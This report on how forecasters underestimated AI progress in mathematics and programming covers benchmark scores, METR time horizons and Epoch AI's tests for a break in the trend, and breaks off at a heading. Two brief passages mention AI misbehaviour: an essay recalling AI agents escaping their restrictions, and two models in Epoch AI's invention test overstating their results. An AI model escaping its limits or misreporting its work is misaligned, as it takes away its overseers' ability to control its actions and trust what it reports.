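Many of those with high forecasts relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so in a year or a year and a half. The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the motion of fluids. One sceptic quoted the Clay Institute's president, who in June 2025 thought AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts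 that the Navier–Stokes solution came in September 2026, with crucial contributions from both people and AI. This was only a few months later than Hassabis had suggested, though the AI model was OpenAI's, not Google DeepMind's. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems, was solved in November.

Even so, the 10% forecast for 2027 may be too high. Dan Mayland explains why in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. For the panel's question, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and its rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. A proof published in 2026 therefore cannot count before 2028. Mayland gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% will probably earn a good score, but we can infer almost nothing from it about when he expected AI to be able to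 do the mathematics.

*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median of 17 forecasters was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. The mathematical result came nine years before that median, but people can still dispute whether the AI worked independently.

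Some mathematicians overestimated how fast AI would progress. In August 2026 Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that the year would end with at least a million conjectures proved and problems solved, and with about 99% of current questions answered. METR, which quotes the prediction, calls it an extreme view. Naskręcki started from a pace of about 1,000 conjectures a month, which would have had to grow more than fivefold every month to total a million between August and December. By early December AI had fallen far short of this. On the mathematician Ben Green's well-known list of 100 open problems, METR counted 13 solutions from 2019 to 2025 and three more in 2026, one of them partial.

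### Programming forecasts

The most accurate forecasts came from a survey at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey, in which 421 people, many in junior AI jobs, predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of the year. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 around the time the survey opened, and the starting scores in this table include o3's results on the benchmarks where it had a score.

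| Benchmark | Tasks | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python projects | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench | Hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

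The forecast for fixing Python faults was too high. Some respondents had argued that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they are on the steep part of the S-curve, and that companies were training hard for this benchmark. Both points were reasonable, and Epoch AI finds it slightly puzzling that scores did not get closer to 90%. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every job better than people by 2030, which is not a typical view, so their accuracy doesn't show that most people saw the progress of 2025 coming. Even this group underestimated the annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, expecting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion.

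Forecasts of time horizons for 2026 proved wrong much sooner. In late 2025, the longest measured 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. In an informal poll at the time, about a dozen METR employees gave on average a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. They also gave a roughly 40% chance that METR would have too few long tasks to settle the question, and 16 hours did turn out to be about the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

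On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR published a forecast of the longest time horizon an AI model would reach by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The record then was about five hours. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, which it lowered to about 12 after fixing an error in its calculation. By early March Cotra had abandoned her forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

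Cotra's explanation of the error is useful because it includes the calculations she could have made. She had relied on a rule of thumb that horizons double twice a year and then raised the result slightly. Other periods in the same data give very different answers:

| Trend used | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026, starting from 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
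| Rule of thumb | 6 months | 20 hours |
| 2024–2025 | 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach at 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 at the start of the survey. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure close to that median, 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

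In August Cotra also scored ten other forecasts from January, two of them about mathematics. She had given an 80% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad, and several systems got perfect scores in July. She had given a 20% chance that an AI would write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra judges that this came true in spirit, though several people doubted that an AI could explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. Forecasts about organising events and making videos were roughly on track, and no AI was close to organising a wedding. Overall she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She noted that she had chosen milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are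 easier than average for AI.

### Why the forecasts missed

Part of the trouble was a lack of data. When the MATH contest began, researchers had published results for only two models, and both had scored close to zero. Scores that low barely reflect improvement, so forecasters had no real trend to extrapolate. A commenter on Steinhardt's first review suggested looking at other benchmarks instead. On one of them, LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. A forecaster who knew of that case would have considered a high score on MATH more likely.

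Extending a trend is generally a reasonable way to forecast. In the institute's 2022 tournament, simply extending current trends gave better forecasts than individual forecasters did across all 38 questions with known outcomes. But many of those questions concerned things that change slowly. The choice of trend matters much more for things that change quickly, as Cotra's table shows.

Forecasters also tended to assume that AI methods would stay the same. The early MATH results came from models that answered without first writing out their working. In Epoch AI's 2024 interviews, Tao correctly said that models were bad at learning from a failed approach. Epoch AI added that developers could use reinforcement learning to improve models' chains of reasoning. None of the four mathematicians had mentioned this method, which OpenAI had already used for its o1 model. A year later, some members of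 the expert panel gave low odds on the Millennium Prize problems because they thought language models could never do such work and AI would need a completely new design.

Steinhardt's second forecast shows how hard it is to allow for new methods, even for a forecaster who tries. He listed several likely sources of improvement on MATH and assumed that only some would materialise, but most did. He also forgot that newer models would learn from more text. The final number was still close to his prediction, partly because the record-setting model had much less specialised mathematical training than Minerva, which he had not expected either.

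A third source of error was judging a problem's difficulty for AI by its difficulty for people. Steinhardt had doubted that models would reach 50% on MATH by 2025 partly because most people would score below that. Members of the expert panel argued that olympiad problems take gifted teenagers an afternoon, while a Millennium Prize problem can take a whole career. Christiano's discussion of the olympiad odds includes examples where difficulty for people and difficulty for machines differed. The third problem of the 2005 olympiad was hard for contestants, but a standard automatic procedure for sums of squares could prove it in one line. One commenter, who had been on the jury of a similar competition, thought that a specialised program might have scored 35 out of 42 in 2015 while being far from able to solve that year's last problem.

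This kind of error can go in either direction. Most adults can easily order a cake and keep track of replies to invitations, but in August 2026 Cotra still could not find a clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish.

### Why a missed forecast does not prove a jump

It is hard to tell whether Cotra's forecast for 2026 failed because the pace of progress changed or because she misjudged a pace that stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after the previous record holder, which had a horizon of about five hours. Extrapolating the trend from 2025 alone gives about 8 hours for the new model, and extrapolating the old seven-month doubling time gives about 6.4. METR estimated 12 hours, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement alone could not rule out even the slower trend. Cotra still had good reasons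 to change her mind, including the 14 tasks of more than eight hours that the model solved at least once.

Milestones with a threshold make this problem worse. A gold medal is either won or not, and AI systems were already close to gold level in 2024. A forecaster who expected the final small improvement to take until 2026 would have been wrong about the 2025 medal but only slightly wrong about AI's ability. The 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave in 2022 is harder to explain as a near miss. Even so, their error does not show whether AI made one large leap in the next three years or a series of ordinary gains that they had not expected.

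Several related misses are also much weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. The institute's forecasters were too low on all four AI questions, but a better language model would improve the results on all of them, so one mistaken belief about language models could explain all four misses.

An accurate forecast does not show that progress was smooth. The best score on FrontierMath had been 2% until o3 raised it to 24%. Forecasters predicted 40% for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%, but their forecast was accurate because they made it after seeing o3's score.

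Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress in mathematics and programming, even after their earlier forecasts had proved too low. If the errors had come only from chance, forecasts would have been too high about as often as too low. Accelerating progress would produce this pattern, but so would steady exponential progress if forecasters kept using an old, slower growth rate or assuming equal yearly gains. The forecasts alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

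### How mathematicians' views changed in 2026

Tao has commented on AI often enough to show how his assessment changed. In September 2024 he compared working with an OpenAI model to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. In March 2026 he called current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics (Nicholson, 2026, *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics*). By August he was telling an audience to assume that AI would soon perform a reasonable fraction of mathematical tasks, and to think about what mathematicians wanted from their work. In that talk he focused on problem solving because AI had affected it most, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

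First Proof, a project that tested whether language models could contribute to research in pure mathematics, published its first results early in the year. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had expected public models to produce two or three clearly correct solutions, and the results were close to that. He said that ten would have been very surprising. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, found others much less sure where things were heading.

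The mood changed considerably over the summer. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, published an essay on 15 September, a week after the news about Navier–Stokes. He recalls that twenty years earlier even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that they should be alarmed by AI agents escaping their restrictions and by AI solving major mathematical problems. Both had now happened, and he thought honesty required him to react as he had once said he would. His 13-year-old daughter joked that she had perhaps two weeks left to become a mathematician. Aaronson expects that nobody will ever again need him to prove a theorem, and he no longer knows what to tell his graduate students about their careers.

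The essay is strong evidence that expectations changed abruptly, but weaker evidence that AI improved suddenly. Aaronson describes progress building over about ten years, from the Go program AlphaGo through language models to reasoning agents, and accelerating in the summer of 2026. He had linked his alarm to particular events, so his view could change within weeks once they happened, even if the ability behind them had been growing for years.

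## What frontier models now do best in mathematics and programming

AI systems' abilities are very uneven, and the results that alarmed Aaronson came from the strongest of them. In 2026 AI systems got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad and rewrote programs of half a million lines. But in October they failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them, and METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that AI models designed.

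### Competition mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of them and scored 28, one point short of gold. People had first translated the problems into formal language, and the slowest solution took three days. A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, kept to the contestants' time limit and scored 35. In July 2026 several systems scored the maximum of 42, so the olympiad can no longer measure further progress. The best score had risen by the value of one problem each year since 2024.

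Scores on the US olympiad, which also sets six proof problems, started much lower. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave the 2025 problems to leading reasoning models within hours of the contest and had experienced judges mark the proofs. Nearly every model scored under 5%; the exception, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 25%. The weaker models did well in competitions that require only a final number, but their proofs skipped essential steps or assumed what they needed to show. Sixteen months later, AI systems were writing perfect solutions to the international olympiad, which has the same format and similar difficulty.

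Finding an answer and writing a proof were therefore quite separate abilities in early 2025. Some of the contrast comes from the marking, because a solution with the right idea and one serious gap earns few points when graded as a proof but full marks when only the final number is checked. So a model that makes slightly fewer errors per step can gain a lot on proofs while its answers barely improve.

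### FrontierMath

FrontierMath tests only the ability to find answers. Its problems are much harder than olympiad problems, and each has a definite answer that a program can compare with the model's. Epoch AI ran many models on it, and these set successive records in its data up to September 2025:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 2% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 9% |
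| o3-mini | January 2025 | 11% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25% |

The table leaves out the score of about 25% that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024, because OpenAI ran the test itself. When Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April, it scored 10%. The two tests used different versions of the model and probably different amounts of answer-time computation. Epoch AI's runs show a climb that lasted until August instead of the apparent leap of December 2024.

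By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%. All these figures cover the first three of the benchmark's four tiers, which range from hard undergraduate problems to early research level. The fourth has about 50 problems that can take specialists weeks. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 31% of them, up from the previous record of 19%. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to most of the questions, so its models' scores warrant some caution. But these results predate the models that proved famous conjectures in the autumn of 2026, and almost certainly understate what those models can do.

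### Lean proofs and counterexamples

A Lean proof must include every detail that a mathematician would leave out, so it can be enormous. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Claude's first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17.4 million lines, and that within days Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Models are well suited to shortening proofs because Lean immediately rejects any cut that breaks the argument. The first version was already valid, but nobody could read 17 million lines to learn why the theorem is true. Lean cannot test whether a model can explain a proof to people, which is a separate ability.

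A counterexample can be much easier to check than a proof. The claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* holds for *n* from 0 to 39 but fails at 40, where the formula gives 41², as anyone can confirm in a minute. Research counterexamples are rarely so simple. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which OpenAI's *Milestone* page describes as 80 years old. The problem concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The conjecture limited how fast this number can grow, so no single arrangement could refute it. The model needed a family of arrangements and a proof that they exceeded the limit as *n* increased.

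### From contest problems to whole programs

Contest programming problems, like those in FrontierMath, are short, fully specified and automatically marked. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 that OpenAI had trained for such contests ranked near the middle of the field. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the model would have won gold with 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university contest, while the best student team solved 11.

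Scores on other programming benchmarks have also approached the maximum. On Aider Polyglot, a set of difficult exercises in several programming languages, GPT-4o scored 23% in August 2024, o1 scored 62% that December and o3-pro scored 85% in June 2025. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bugs in Python projects, had reached 80.9% by the end of 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, after finding faulty tests and signs that the solutions had been in models' training data.

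Longer tasks give a better idea of recent progress. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reliably solved only four of METR's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, though it solved 14 at least once. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that AI agents had by then written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, though the results were imperfect. Cotra describes these tasks as very well specified. A C compiler, for example, has to follow a published standard, and existing compilers show what its output should do.

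Rewriting a program in another language is even better specified, because the old program defines the right behaviour in every case. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, describes moving this tool for running JavaScript programs from the Zig language to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines. Anthropic owns Bun, so this is a company's account of its own product. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent, which produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with support from a team, and the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team one or two years.

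These rewrites are much larger than anything in METR's original collection, but they provide little evidence about how well agents can design a program from scratch. Bun's original developers had already decided what it should do. An agent could work on one part at a time and compare old and new behaviour after each change.

### Jobs that people actually assign

The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects that clients once paid professionals to do. People judge whether each AI result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best agent still falls short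 of the professional on most projects, but the highest success rate has risen about sixteenfold in 13 months.

OpenAI has also measured how agents perform on its own researchers' requests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers both the help that coding agents give and the places where their performance remains uneven. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimates these rates of success without human intervention:

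| Time the task takes a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Performance also varied a lot by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running a finished model).

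### Naam's argument about horizons at OpenAI and Google

These internal results are far below what benchmark horizons suggest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's November estimates that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such figures badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark, so they choose tasks that are more clear-cut than real work.

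Naam estimated horizons from OpenAI's data and from figures that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He compared them with the horizons predicted from the same models' scores on the capability index. At 80% reliability, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. He also compared his estimates with the predicted horizon of the best model available on 1 September, which was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The first pair of ratios is more informative, because the second also includes the gap between each company's agents and the best model available.

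The choice of 80% reliability matters a great deal. METR's type of curve can be fitted to the two success rates in the table above, with each range of task lengths represented by its geometric midpoint, 2.8 or 5.7 hours. This is a rough calculation, especially for the 80% horizon, which lies well below two hours:

| Horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
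| 50% reliability | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% reliability | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 16-minute figure matches an adjusted estimate by Naam, which Faisal reports. Naam is right that the 80% horizon grew slowly. But the 50% horizon, calculated from the same four success rates, doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's benchmark trend. Success rates fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. Agents had improved greatly on long tasks but still weren't dependable on short ones. Naam's claim that real progress is much slower than the forecasts is therefore well supported for work that needs high reliability, but much less so for work where a person can discard the failures.

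Naam's essay also lists three objections from critics, including that the capability index may be a poor basis for predicting horizons. METR's own estimate avoids this problem, and at 50% reliability it is still about 18 times OpenAI's internal figure, assuming a 40-hour working week.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic is far ahead. That could explain the ratios of 133 and 177, but not the ones that compare each model with itself. There is little direct evidence about Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping competitors, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision.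 The figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings and can't be converted into a horizon.

The last objection is that some of the assigned tasks were impossible. A researcher may ask for an experiment that cannot work or forget to give the agent access to a file. Since 80% reliability allows only one failure in five, even a few such tasks would shorten the horizon considerably. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, excluding them from the calculation above would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44, which would still leave a more than tenfold gap.

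Differences in whose time is measured may explain more of the gap. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's categories refer to the time its own researchers would need. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix a few problems in METR's own code. If the same ratio applied at OpenAI, the 2.2-hour horizon would be 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale, which could account for most of the gap at 50% reliability. A few fixes in one codebase are a weak basis for that correction, and it would still leave a gap at 80%. But the shorter, internal figures are more relevant to a company deciding how much of its experienced researchers' work it can delegate.

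### Judgment and invention

METR's November 2026 update includes a few tasks without quick or automatic feedback. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Newsroom America also reports that the researchers rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In another task, models rated the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks are too few to support a trend like the one for software.

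In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their better results don't show whether they are more inventive.

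The test covered only one invention, and the human method was presumably chosen because it had worked. Most human researchers given the same budget might also fail to match it. The test is still more relevant than many others because it used a recent advance. METR (2026) had warned in July that agents might solve textbook problems in AI research well without being able to improve algorithms that experts have already optimised.

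In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment, complained about "AI slop", and said people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents may therefore contribute useful ideas when they work with experts, even if they do poorly when they have to choose every step themselves.

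### How well checkability predicts the profile

A common explanation for this profile is that AI is strong where a program can grade the answer, because developers can most easily use automatic rewards in training there. The main results fit this explanation only partly. Percentages in different rows of this table are not on a common scale.

| Task | Who or what judges the result | Result |
|---|---|---|
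| Olympiad proofs in English | Human markers | Full marks, July 2026 |
| Faults in Python projects | Automatic tests | 80.9%, end of 2025 |
| Freelance projects | Human comparison with a professional's work | 41.3%, November 2026 |
| FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 | Automatic comparison of answers | 40.7%, end of 2025 |
| Matching a new training method | Measured improvement after training | 15% of the human gain, October 2026 |
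| Designing AI evaluations | METR's researchers | None useful, November 2026 |

The last row and the rewrites of whole programs fit the explanation well. The olympiad fits less clearly, because proofs in English are formal but a program cannot check them. However, similar problems exist in forms that a program can check, and skill gained on those could carry over to written proofs.

Epoch AI's invention task is harder to explain, because the models did very badly even though its result is a number produced by an experiment and can be checked. OpenAI's inference code is another exception. Engineers can test whether such code runs correctly and fast, but agents failed three quarters of the complex tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of the checks that involved watching a training run, which requires more interpretation.

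Models also perform unevenly within METR's software tasks, succeeding easily at some tasks of a given length and almost always failing at others. Checkability alone cannot explain this, since a program scores all of the tasks. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, which analyzes the pattern, concludes that several factors matter and that they are correlated in complicated ways.

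Differences in how much time and money each check takes seem to explain some of these exceptions. Lean can reject a faulty proof step almost immediately, so a model can try many alternatives. Testing a training method requires training a model, so even a budget of thousands of dollars pays for far fewer attempts. The amount of guidance in the task matters too. Someone rewriting Bun can copy an existing program, but the only guide to inventing a training method is a score to improve.

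In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) raises a different objection, that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. The Remote Labor Index supports his view. Its best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% between October 2025 and November 2026, while the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 40.7% between late 2024 and the end of 2025. The two benchmarks measure very different things, but scores on the Remote Labor Index, which uses human judges, followed almost the same path about a year later.

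Todd gives other examples. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Another benchmark compares how models and experts score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. A third benchmark measures research taste by how efficiently a model designs experiments, and progress on it sped up around the start of 2026.

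These examples are good evidence that models are improving at more than mathematics and programming. They are weaker evidence about the work that is hardest to check, because each needed a marking scheme before anyone could plot a trend. The philosophy benchmark uses experts' scores as an answer key, and the research taste benchmark measures how much computation a model needs to reach a given result. Todd concedes that conceptual reasoning, creative writing and research taste may be improving more slowly than average.

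He also suggests that discovering better learning algorithms is probably a verifiable task, so AI might manage it within as little as a year. Epoch AI's test is close to that task, and the models available in 2026 scored low on it, which shows that being able to verify the result was not enough for them to succeed.

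## Tests for a break in the trend

A bend seen in hindsight in a plot of AI scores may be due to chance, because only a few models set records each year. To test for a real break, researchers fit several rival curves to the scores known at some past date and compare how well each predicts later scores. Fitting the old scores well is not enough, because a flexible curve can follow noise.

For example, suppose an index stands at 100, 110, 120, 140 and 160 in five successive half-years. A straight line, a line with one corner and a quadratic curve (which steepens steadily) give these results:

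| Curve | Largest error on the five known scores | Next prediction | Prediction after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 6 | 171 | 186 |
| Line with a corner at the third score | 0 | 180 | 200 |
| Quadratic | 1.7 | 186 | 216 |

The quadratic fits the known scores nearly as well as the line with a corner, but their predictions for a year later differ by 16 points. Two more scores would help distinguish between the curves more than the first five did.

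### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) applies this test to four metrics. The first is the capability index, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5. The second is the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, which rises in a straight line if the horizon doubles at a steady rate. The third is a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from models' answers to individual questions, including those in FrontierMath and the hardest level of MATH. The fourth is an index it built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which a model gets five attempts to submit working machine learning code and has no outside tools.

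Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. In this table, *t* is the time in years since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | *a* + *bt* | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and other models | Allows both a level shift and a slope change |
| Line with at most one corner | One or two slopes, whichever the data justify | Allows a slope change at any date |
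| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*<sup>2</sup> | The rate rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*p*</sup>, with *p* above 1 | Acceleration set by the power *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*<sup>*ct*</sup> | The rate rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*<sub>0</sub> − *t*) | Progress becomes infinite at a particular date |

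The choice of curve affects forecasts. If the reasoning split is right, progress moved to a faster but constant rate, whereas a hyperbola fitted to the same data implies that progress will keep accelerating.

Epoch AI first fitted all eight curves to only the earliest scores, up to January 2024 for METR's horizons and June 2024 for the capability index. It measured how far each curve was from the scores of the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It had chosen the six-month period beforehand as a compromise, because a shorter period would hardly test a forecast and a longer one would leave too little data. It also checked other periods, from the next score alone to a year.

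Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two had a value for every day. One carried the last record forward, and the other drew a line from each record to the next. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

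Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models predicted scores best on the capability index, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. By this test, scores jumped around 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, whose scores then rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

Epoch AI does not treat the reasoning split as proven. It tested the ranking of curves by removing single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, and checking whether a different curve then ranked first. Several other accelerating curves fit individual metrics about as well, so Epoch AI cannot give a precise growth rate. The division between reasoning and other models is also imprecise, because developers were increasing both answer-time computation and reinforcement learning in the same few months, and a comparison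 by date cannot separate these changes.

The three metrics that showed a break are weaker evidence than three independent tests would be. They cover many of the same models. Epoch AI points out that they also concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers had targeted and which suit training with automatic rewards. Epoch AI chose its curves in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have done well. The test shows that the split helps predict progress after the change, but no curve fitted in January 2024 could have predicted the change itself.

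WeirdML might show no break because developers had not trained models to work with so few attempts and no tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change of slope. The result is a reason to doubt that every ability sped up, though it comes from only one benchmark.

### METR's shrinking doubling times

On METR's plot, a break would appear as a change in the doubling time of horizons. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated this time at about seven months. METR tried other curves on models released up to March 2025, and found that a constant doubling time fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. At that point there was little sign of acceleration.

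In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated separate doubling times for 2024 and 2025, and judged that progress had become perhaps 50% faster than before. Some arguments for very fast progress had allowed for a horizon of eight hours by that August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes.

| Source of the estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
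|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Newsroom America, November 2026 | METR's plot before the November update | 4 months | 8 times |
| METR's November 2026 estimate, as reported by Faisal | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

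Growth in METR's time horizons appears to have sped up once, by about a factor of two, and then kept roughly the new pace through 2026. Much of the decline in the table's doubling times comes from later estimates leaving out the slow early years. Cotra's calculation from 2025 alone had already given 3.5 months, so the latest estimate shows no further speed-up.

METR's switch to a larger task collection in January 2026 does not seem to have created the faster trend by itself. METR recalculated the time horizons of 14 models on the new collection, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals.

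A single new model is weak evidence for a change in the doubling time. If two trends start at the same point, and one doubles every seven months and the other every four, they take about nine months to differ by a factor of two. METR's estimate for one model can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

Errors that affect every model in the same way distort the trend less. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would still be right. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler tested this with METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and treats the average as exact. The reanalysis allowed for failed attempts, averages based on very few people, and tasks that no one had completed.

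None of these changes moved the doubling time by as much as 10%, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster than a typical professional. If horizons really grew 200-fold over some period, but the recorded times for the long tasks were half what they should be, METR would have measured 100-fold growth and a doubling time about 15% too long. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

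Another weakness of the plot, which matters more for recent models, is that METR's tasks became too easy to measure a jump just as a model arrived that many people thought was one. The model was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours in the same update as the model's result, on 8 May 2026. Kinniment and colleagues extended the task collection in November, under a title that describes model capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

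### The step at Claude Mythos Preview

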